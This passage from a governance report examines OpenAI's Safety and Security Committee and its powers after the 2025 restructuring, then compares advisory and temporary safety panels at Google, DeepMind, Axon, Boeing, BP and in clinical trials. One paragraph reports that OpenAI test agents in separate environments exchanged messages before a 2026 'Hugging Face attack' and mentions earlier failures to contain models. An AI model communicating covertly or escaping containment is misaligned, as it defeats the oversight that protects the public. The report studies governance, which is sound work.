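| 16 September 2024 | OpenAI | Delay it "along with the full board" until safety concerns are addressed |
| 27 October 2025 | California Department of Justice | Require mitigations, up to a halt, even within risk thresholds |
| November 2025 | Kolter, in an interview | "Request delays" until the company meets certain conditions |
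| May 2026 | Kolter, in court | Had formally requested a delay twice |

The California memorandum treats the power to halt a release as one the SSC already had, whereas Delaware's summary says only that the committee "will have" it. Kolter supported California's version in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), saying that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

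If that is right, OpenAI understated the committee's power when it announced the changes in 2024. Without the text of the consent, it is also unclear whether managers were required to get the committee's approval before launching a model in 2024. The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with "current practice", but managers may have waited for the committee's agreement only informally.

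The SSC's powers needed to be explicit in 2025 partly because the restructuring that October ended the nonprofit's general control of the business. Until then, the nonprofit had management-level control, so its board could in principle stop any product for any reason, and the SSC could rely on that power. After the restructuring, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, a veto over certain corporate changes and its authority over safety and security.

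OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice made it harder for the company to take back the committee's power quietly. The September 2024 terms were only OpenAI's description of its own arrangements. Neither side can terminate the signed agreement alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute under it. Even if the agreement gave the committee no new powers, it gave an outside official a reason to ask about changes to the powers the committee already had.

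### How officials and critics read the 2025 terms

Both attorneys general presented the terms as a success. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". An essay in Claims Journal (2026) more cautiously listed the committee's power to halt releases among steps that "might help" keep people safe.

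The most detailed critical reading is Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of lawyers and advocates, including a former OpenAI employee, that had campaigned against the restructuring. The coalition still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but it called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important improvement on the original plan. It also said that because the SSC's members owe duties to the charity and its beneficiaries, the attorneys general can intervene if the committee lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

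Critics worried mainly about the scope of the committee's power. Some of its limits are in documents that the public can't read, and others may not be defined at all. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI Group's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", although the Foundation has sole authority over them. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract could count as a safety matter because of what the models might do, or as an ordinary sale. If the company decides how to classify it, the company also decides whether the committee has a right to approve it.

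Another objection is that the directors have divided loyalties. Apart from Kolter, every Foundation director in October 2025 also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles separate. It added that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. The memorandum's answer is annual training on directors' duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

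The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It held about 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, and will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition feared this could bias the SSC towards early releases. Paragraph 8 forbids the committee's members to consider any interest except the mission, and its plain wording bars them from considering the Foundation's own investment. But outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because a director who cares about the share price can give a mission-based reason for the same vote. The coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of each important decision.

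The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, and lets the Foundation's board settle disagreements about how much is reasonable. The Foundation can demand help for the SSC under these terms, but the memorandum does not set a minimum number of staff or require the Foundation to ask. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, incorrectly states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly.

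Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a member of the coalition, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments might matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, or might be just "words on paper".

### The committee since the restructuring

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Six months later he gave a partial answer under oath in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times" and that on many other occasions its requests for information or data had held up a model before the final review. He also testified that the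 committee had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. It also shows that a reviewer can slow a launch without using its strongest power, since a request for missing data may be enough. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which the SSC refused a launch the company strongly wanted, but none is public. When OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026, for example, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the SSC.

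The Hugging Face attack raised harder questions about what the committee knew. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May 2026 that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about this or about earlier failures to contain models. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee its investigation. The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC's part-time members, although it had hired people to manage its grants. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives a nonprofit committee the final say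 on safety.

On 16 November 2026, California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than the 2025 memorandum. A state can evidently pursue OpenAI over safety without relying on the committee's powers.

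OpenAI appointed a second Foundation-only director seven weeks before its one-year deadline. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they also joined OpenAI Group's board and so did not count. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its own board and the SSC, but not to OpenAI Group's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that his appointment met the requirement but called it the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

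California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" Foundation director, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would give up a seat at the company, but Christiano was new, so nobody had to. His appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires only that the Foundation have two such directors within a year. "Current" in the California text could also mean a person who holds office when the year ends.

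Christiano has technical knowledge and is unusually blunt about the risks. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

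Based on public information, the committee now appears to have five members: Kolter, who chairs it, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. It had four members when Christiano joined, and OpenAI has announced no departures since. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, while the other three are also directors of the company whose releases they review. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but if the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of one of those three to stop a model's release.

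## What became of company panels that could only advise?

OpenAI's SSC was purely advisory for less than four months, but panels of outsiders rarely gain powers beyond giving advice. Google, its sister company DeepMind, Axon and OpenAI each appointed a group of outsiders whose advice the company could refuse. Only Google's council had a fixed end date, although DeepMind's reviewers at first served one-year terms.

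### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the council at a San Francisco conference on 26 March 2019. It was to advise on hard cases under Google's AI principles. Google had adopted these the previous June, after employees protested against Project Maven, which supplied AI to the US Air Force for analysing drone images. The council's eight members were appointed for the year and included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns.

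Google named the members and the kinds of question they would consider in its written announcement, but did not explain what it would do with their advice. It did not promise them access to unreleased products or a reply to their recommendations, and it mentioned no budget, staff or pay. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said on stage that the council would examine projects and report on whether they broke the principles, but could not veto them. He added that the reports "will help keep us honest". That would have depended on who could read them, and Google planned to publish only a summary of the discussions, so a critical finding about a particular project might never have reached the public.

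Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and appointing her so soon after Maven looked tactless. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics accused her of hostility to LGBTQ people and immigrants. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Google had said it wanted "diverse perspectives", and a company with customers across the political spectrum has some reason to consult conservatives. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, replied that such a group should base its work on international human rights law, and that this ruled out anyone with a record of discrimination.

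Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, because the council could not work as the company had wanted "in the current environment". The council had been due to hold its first meeting that month, and it published no advice. Google could have removed James or defended her appointment, but it had little to cite for either because it had not published its criteria for choosing members or any rules for removing them.

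Some critics thought the council would have achieved little even with different members. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings in a year were unlikely to change the course of research or product development. Gregory wanted the group to have the authority to reject projects. The employees who signed the petition had no formal role in the council, but they affected Google's decisions within days, as the Maven protesters had done the year before.

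### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016 and appointed nine outsiders to review it. The unit's first product was Streams, a mobile app that alerts hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in late 2015 for testing the app. Press criticism of the transfer began in April 2016, and patient data became the reviewers' most important subject.

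The reviewers chose their own agenda, and their only fixed duty was to publish an annual report. The first, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), described "almost unfettered access" to the unit's work, including unredacted copies of its contracts. The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had picked them, admitted in the same report that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about this.

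DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the panel could hire without the company's approval. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. The reviewers worked unpaid as a sign of their independence, but by the end of the year they considered this unsustainable because the workload was heavy and some were losing money. They also found one year too short to understand the subject properly, and proposed staggered three-year terms. A 90-day board has only a quarter of a year, so it needs a much narrower question than whether the company is behaving well.

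With no expertise of their own in some areas, the reviewers commissioned specialists:

| Who did the work | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mills & Reeve, a law firm | Did DeepMind break data protection law, its contracts or patients' confidence? | DeepMind only processed data on the Royal Free's behalf; no evidence of a breach of contract or confidence |
| First Base Technologies, a security firm | How secure were the app, its data connections and the data centre? | Eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity |
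| Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy | Can hospital staff use Streams safely? | Twelve recommendations, including tests with a wider range of users and a better way to handle large numbers of alerts |
| Clinical specialists | Could the unit's projects help patients? | Promising, but DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce them |

The legal opinion also showed the limits of the panel's mandate. If DeepMind only processed the data for the Royal Free, the hospital was responsible for making sure the transfer was lawful, and the panel had no authority to review the hospital. One day before the report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act by supplying the records. The regulator agreed with the panel's lawyers about DeepMind's legal role, but it could also examine the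 hospital. DeepMind conceded that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and the public's likely fears, and wrote, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked how DeepMind had responded to its earlier advice. DeepMind had published its new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil, and it had repaired some security weaknesses and scheduled work on others. It had replaced a yes/no button in Streams that the panel's experts considered ambiguous. It had also set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers to comment on its work, and the panel rated public engagement as the most improved area. But DeepMind still had not clearly explained its relationship with Google to the public, a problem the panel had pointed out a year earlier.

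The panel's concern about Google now went beyond communication to whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises. It asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered it to break a promise, and whether a new chief executive could drop the promises. Many of the promises went further than the law required, so no regulator would enforce them. The panel recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also drew up 12 principles, on matters such as privacy, fair profits and competition, and DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against them every year.

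The reviewers' terms changed at about the same time. They would each receive £6,157 a year, which they had proposed. At DeepMind's request, they agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. DeepMind still couldn't stop them from publishing, but they could no longer warn the public immediately. The company's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members.

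In June 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) said that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team was moving to Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the review panel. DeepMind's explanation, reproduced by MacSurfer, was that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global project.

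The panel may have continued for some months. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google was disbanding it after talk of a restructuring. According to that report, members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. The complaint about access seems to conflict with the first annual report and with Suleyman and King's *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017), which said that the panel had received "full access". The members may have become less satisfied over time, or they may have been more candid in private.

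In either case, the move to Google showed that the panel had been right to worry about promises that depend on an owner's goodwill. The panel's own existence depended on such a promise. In 2017 it had thanked DeepMind for assurances that its funding would be "an ongoing commitment", and by June 2018 it had recruited three new reviewers. DeepMind ended the panel by reorganising the business, without having to dispute any of its findings.

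### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon's board advised the company on the ethics of its police technology from 2018. Its members were experts in AI, policing, privacy and civil liberties, and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supported their work. Board members could see products long before the public did. Axon had also committed to consulting them, though not to following their advice.

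For several years the board influenced whether Axon sold certain products at all, as well as how products were designed. In 2019 Axon followed the board's recommendation and announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body-worn cameras. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

This relationship ended in a dispute over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon first raised the idea with the board more than a year before the break, as a tool that might let police disarm someone without firing a gun. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board voted 8–4 in the spring of 2022 against even a limited pilot study. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had just begun to write a public report on the proposal.

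On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality", he wrote (quoted in Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). Axon planned to place the drones in schools and other public buildings in advance and link them to surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use, and it had warned the company for years against constant live surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, later told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

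Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but could not accept its rush to announce a different and more intrusive plan without consulting them. Sources disagree about the board's size. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13 members, The Markup gives 12, and Schuett and colleagues give 11. The last figure must be too low for that spring, since 12 members voted on the pilot.

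Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* summarises an Associated Press interview in which Smith defended the announcement. He argued that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. An early announcement does give people outside the company a chance to object, but the board was already preparing a public report that would have opened the same debate and included its objections and proposed controls.

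Axon paused the project within days of the announcement, as Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported. In April 2023, however, Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September, a spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

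In September 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls it independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later, reporters found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports and recommendations also appeared to be gone from the site, and their former address led to Smith's letter about the pause.

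The former members continued their work outside the company and, in January 2023, published a report that called for accuracy and safety thresholds for Taser drones, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any use of force. By then they could no longer see Axon's plans. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from the board, concluded that ethics advice is worthwhile but that "law needs to be a backstop".

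### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its Expert Council in October 2025, after informally consulting many of the members earlier that year. Its members study subjects such as child development, psychiatry and how people use computers. In the announcement, OpenAI said their role was "to advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI, and kept the final say for itself. It had already written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions while the company "remains accountable".

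Members meet regularly with the teams they advise, but the announcement does not mention a budget, staff, or a right to see particular documents or publish findings. It states more clearly who makes the decisions than Google's 2019 announcement did, but it gives the advisers fewer guarantees than DeepMind gave its reviewers.

OpenAI credits individual council members with advising on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits council experts with helping on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. In these cases the company wanted to build the feature and needed advice on how to do it well.

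A planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, was a harder test because many of the advisers opposed it. Council members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them at a January 2026 meeting that it was going ahead. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children could find ways to access the feature. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

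OpenAI did not change its plan at that meeting. In March it postponed the launch, saying other products had priority, and later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which relays a Financial Times report. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

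The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. Employees had also raised concerns, and investors thought the risk was too high for the likely reward. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given millions of them access to erotic chats. A company might well have delayed the feature because of the error rate alone. The council's unanimous objection may have made the other warnings harder to dismiss, but the public knows about it only because people familiar with the meeting spoke to a reporter.

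### What access, publication and resignation achieved

In these four cases, advisers brought about the most changes through early access to products. Those who saw a product early could alter the wording of an alert or the design of a button, and at Axon they helped keep facial recognition off body cameras. This influence is easy to underestimate because successful advice often leaves no public record. It is also the easiest kind for a company to withdraw. Axon bypassed its board when the chief executive wanted to move quickly, and OpenAI presented adult mode to its council as a decision already made.

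Publishing their recommendations allowed the DeepMind reviewers to return a year later and report which ones the company had carried out. DeepMind answered many of them point by point. Publication was less effective on the most important question, which was whether the company's promises would survive a decision by its owner. The warning remains on record, and both reports are still available on a University of Cambridge website. The work of Axon's board, by contrast, disappeared from a site that the company controlled. Before its term ends, a temporary panel should arrange for someone outside the company to host its report.

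Resignation brought the quickest visible response. Axon paused the drone within days, although the resignations came amid wider public criticism and probably weren't the only cause. The members could resign only once, and doing so ended their access. The company could then replace them with a council under one of its own executives. On a board with a fixed term, the threat of resignation also weakens over time, because the company loses little when a member leaves two weeks before the end. Members therefore have the most leverage early in the term, when they have had the least time to learn whether a release is dangerous.

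## What do temporary safety panels in aviation, oil and medicine show?

AI companies have run only a few temporary safety reviews, and most ended too recently or too abruptly to show whether their effects last. Aviation, oil and medicine have a longer record. Boeing and BP each set up a temporary panel after fatal accidents, and later investigations found some of what changed and what did not. In medicine, drug companies routinely appoint a committee to monitor a single clinical trial. All these bodies normally make recommendations, and the company decides whether to follow them.

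### Boeing's committee on airplane policies

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the plane's nose down. On 4 April 2019, Boeing's board created the temporary Committee on Airplane Policies and Processes. Its members were four of Boeing's own directors, led by the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani. Boeing's chief executive announced in *Statement from Boeing CEO Dennis Muilenburg* that the committee would "confirm the effectiveness" of the company's safety policies and recommend improvements. This wording assumed that the policies worked, which was in serious doubt after two crashes.

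Much of what outsiders know about the committee comes from a lawsuit in which shareholders accused Boeing's directors of neglecting safety. Delaware judge Morgan Zurn's opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), sets out their account, which a court accepts as true at that early stage. By that account, the committee held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts from inside and outside Boeing, but Giambastiani was the only director present at more than half of them. A month passed before the committee formally asked for information about the causes of the crashes.

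The Boeing committee's members were also close to the people under review. Two weeks before the board created the committee, Giambastiani had sent Muilenburg, the chief executive, an article and pointed out a comment that blamed the pilots. Another member, Edward Liddy, had praised Muilenburg's efforts while Muilenburg was trying to keep the planes flying. Still, the committee heard presentations on seven topics that no earlier board briefing had covered, and the executives in charge of engineering and safety at Boeing's airliner business briefed the directors for the first time.

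The committee reported on 26 August 2019, after less than five months, and the full board adopted its advice. Boeing (2019) published six recommendations a month later:

- Create a Product and Services Safety organisation to investigate employees' safety concerns and cases of undue pressure, with a direct line to a permanent committee of directors.
- Have all engineers report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.
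- Set up a programme to record design requirements and lessons from past projects.
- Send every report of a possible safety problem to the chief engineer.
- Work with airlines to re-examine assumptions about cockpit design and pilots.
- Extend the work of the company's Safety Promotion Center to all its sites.

Five days later, Boeing (2019) announced that Muilenburg was acting on all six. He had already chosen a head for the new safety organisation, and he promised to extend a "safety management system", a formal process for finding and controlling risks, across the company. A company can change its reporting lines this quickly, but changing how thousands of people work takes much longer. The board voted to remove Muilenburg that December, before he could finish the work.

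### The permanent committee that followed

The temporary committee had also recommended a permanent one, and the board created the Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. Giambastiani became its chair, joined by Lynn Good, another member of the temporary committee, and Lawrence Kellner, a former airline chief executive. Giambastiani and Good knew the reasons behind each recommendation, but they would also help judge the results of their own advice.

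The permanent committee has a broad mandate but little formal power. Under Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), it reviews matters such as product development, quality management and dealings with regulators, and makes recommendations to the full board. It can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense, and executives must report significant safety events at every meeting. Any committee action needs at least two votes. The charter gives the committee no power to halt production or deliveries, and the board can remove any member at any time.

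OpenAI's SSC therefore has more formal authority than its counterpart at Boeing, although both are standing committees that began with or grew out of a short review. Boeing's committee may need less authority because a regulator can stop its planes from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX three weeks before Boeing's temporary committee existed and kept it out of service for 20 months. That committee never had to decide whether the plane was fit to fly. A review board at an AI company may have to judge a model that no regulator has stopped.

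### What happened at Boeing afterwards

In September 2021, the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed Boeing shareholders' main claim against the company's directors to proceed. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks to them, and then to monitor it. Before April 2019, none of the board's five standing committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' warnings about the 737 MAX never reached the directors. In February 2019, four months after the first crash, the board postponed any investigation of its own.

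The ruling concerns the years before the review, so it is poor evidence of the review's quality. Zurn mentioned the temporary committee mainly to show what the board had lacked until then. The directors denied wrongdoing and settled for $237.5 million before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. AP's *Judge OKs Boeing Settlement with Investors Over 737 Max* (2022) reports that insurers would pay.

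Boeing also promised further changes, which suggests that the shareholders thought the 2019 reforms incomplete. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser, these included another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns. For AI companies incorporated in Delaware, the case suggests that a single review is a weak defence if the directors stop asking for safety reports once it ends.

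Accident investigators provide better evidence about the reforms. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), that the four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets. Nobody created the required record, so no inspector checked the plug after they closed it.

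Boeing had struggled to get workers to follow its instructions for removing parts for at least ten years before the accident. The problem therefore existed when the temporary committee was working in 2019, but it would be unfair to blame that committee for missing a factory failure when its assignment was design and development. The permanent committee has less of an excuse because its mandate has always included production, though outsiders don't know what managers told it about the missing records.

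The accident also showed that formal approval of a safety system does not guarantee that the system is adequate. The FAA accepted the airliner division's safety management system in 2020, but the division was still developing the system when it built the plane in 2023. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) calls the system inadequate in the two years before the accident.

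Congress ordered a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel began work in March 2023. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Review Panel* lists 29 December 2023 as the date the panel's temporary charter would expire, but the experts kept meeting until February 2024. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long. But confidentiality agreements prevented them from using assistants, and some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

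The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees could not explain the company's safety-culture programme, and some doubted that the safety management system would last. Boeing tracked how many people completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. The experts also found that Boeing had reorganised the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, which left managers fewer ways to retaliate against them, although managers could still influence their pay.

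The FAA announced in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were to Boeing. This evidence suggests that the 2019 review changed Boeing's organisation chart more than its working habits. It can't show how Boeing would have fared without the review, and experienced staff had also left during the pandemic. But it shows the value of sending different people back after a few years to interview employees, because Boeing's own documents would have given a much better impression.

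### BP's panel on its US refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. That August, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, issued an urgent recommendation that BP set up an independent review. BP's board of directors appointed 11 outsiders, led by former US secretary of state James Baker. A Department of Energy (2007) safety advisory describes their task as assessing the company's oversight of safety management. They studied BP's five US refineries, including Texas City, but their task did not include determining the cause of the explosion.

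BP paid for the panel, but its members were far more independent of the company than Boeing's four directors were of Boeing. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) included a former US senator, a trade union safety specialist and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed staff from the factory floor to senior management, surveyed the workforce and sent technical consultants to examine the plants. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* praised the work as thorough, independent and credible.

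The panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The panel's main explanation, CBS News reported, was that BP had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, and BP's injury rates had improved. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and leaks, which are rare but can kill many people at once, so a refinery can have few injuries for years and still be close to disaster. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a drop in offensive chatbot replies as evidence that its autonomous agents were under control.

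One of the panel's ten recommendations was that, after it disbanded, BP should have an independent monitor who would report to the board of directors for five years. Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* records that the panel also wanted the directors to report publicly on progress. In 2007, BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, as the monitor. Wilson already knew the refineries and the reasoning behind the recommendations, which would have taken a newcomer months to learn. But he was checking advice he had helped to write, and he reported to the company that had appointed him.

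The monitoring did not ensure quick results, since a monitor can tell directors that work is late but cannot order the refinery to do it. In October 2009, more than two years into Wilson's term, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed fines of about $87 million against BP over hazards at Texas City. Most of that sum was for problems that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion.

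Six months later, on 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil into the sea for 87 days. Neither the Baker panel nor Wilson had examined BP's offshore drilling. The panel's assignment covered refineries because it followed from the Texas City refinery explosion. A different part of BP, with its own managers and contractors, drilled for oil.

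Deepwater Horizon is therefore not evidence that the panel gave bad advice about refineries. The fines at Texas City are more relevant to that, although they concern only one of the five sites. Deepwater Horizon does suggest that BP had not applied the panel's central lesson widely enough. The explosion was a failure of process safety, yet earlier that day visiting executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had again celebrated personal safety, congratulating the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cause lost working time.

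BP responded to the blowout with another fixed-term monitor, this time for drilling. In 2012 it appointed Carl Sandlin to track the recommendations of its internal investigation into the accident. BP and Boeing had each based a review's scope on the last accident, and the next one happened in another part of the business. AI companies face the same risk if, for example, a lawsuit leads them to review how a chatbot responds to teenagers but not what their coding agents can do. As an easy precaution, the panel could name other products or teams where the same weakness is likely, even if it has no time to investigate them.

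### Committees that monitor clinical trials

In a clinical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or to an alternative, such as an existing drug or a placebo. To avoid bias, they often keep patients, doctors and the company from knowing who receives which treatment until the end, a practice called blinding. A data monitoring committee therefore looks at the results at intervals during the trial, so that somebody will notice if the new drug is killing people. The committee is a small group of doctors, statisticians and sometimes ethicists.

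According to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance, these committees advise the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) on patients' safety and on whether the trial can still answer its question. The sponsor usually makes the final decision. A committee normally lasts as long as its trial, although the agency's February 2024 draft revision also discusses committees that oversee a whole programme of trials. Because the trial has a planned end, nobody needs to decide separately when the committee should finish.

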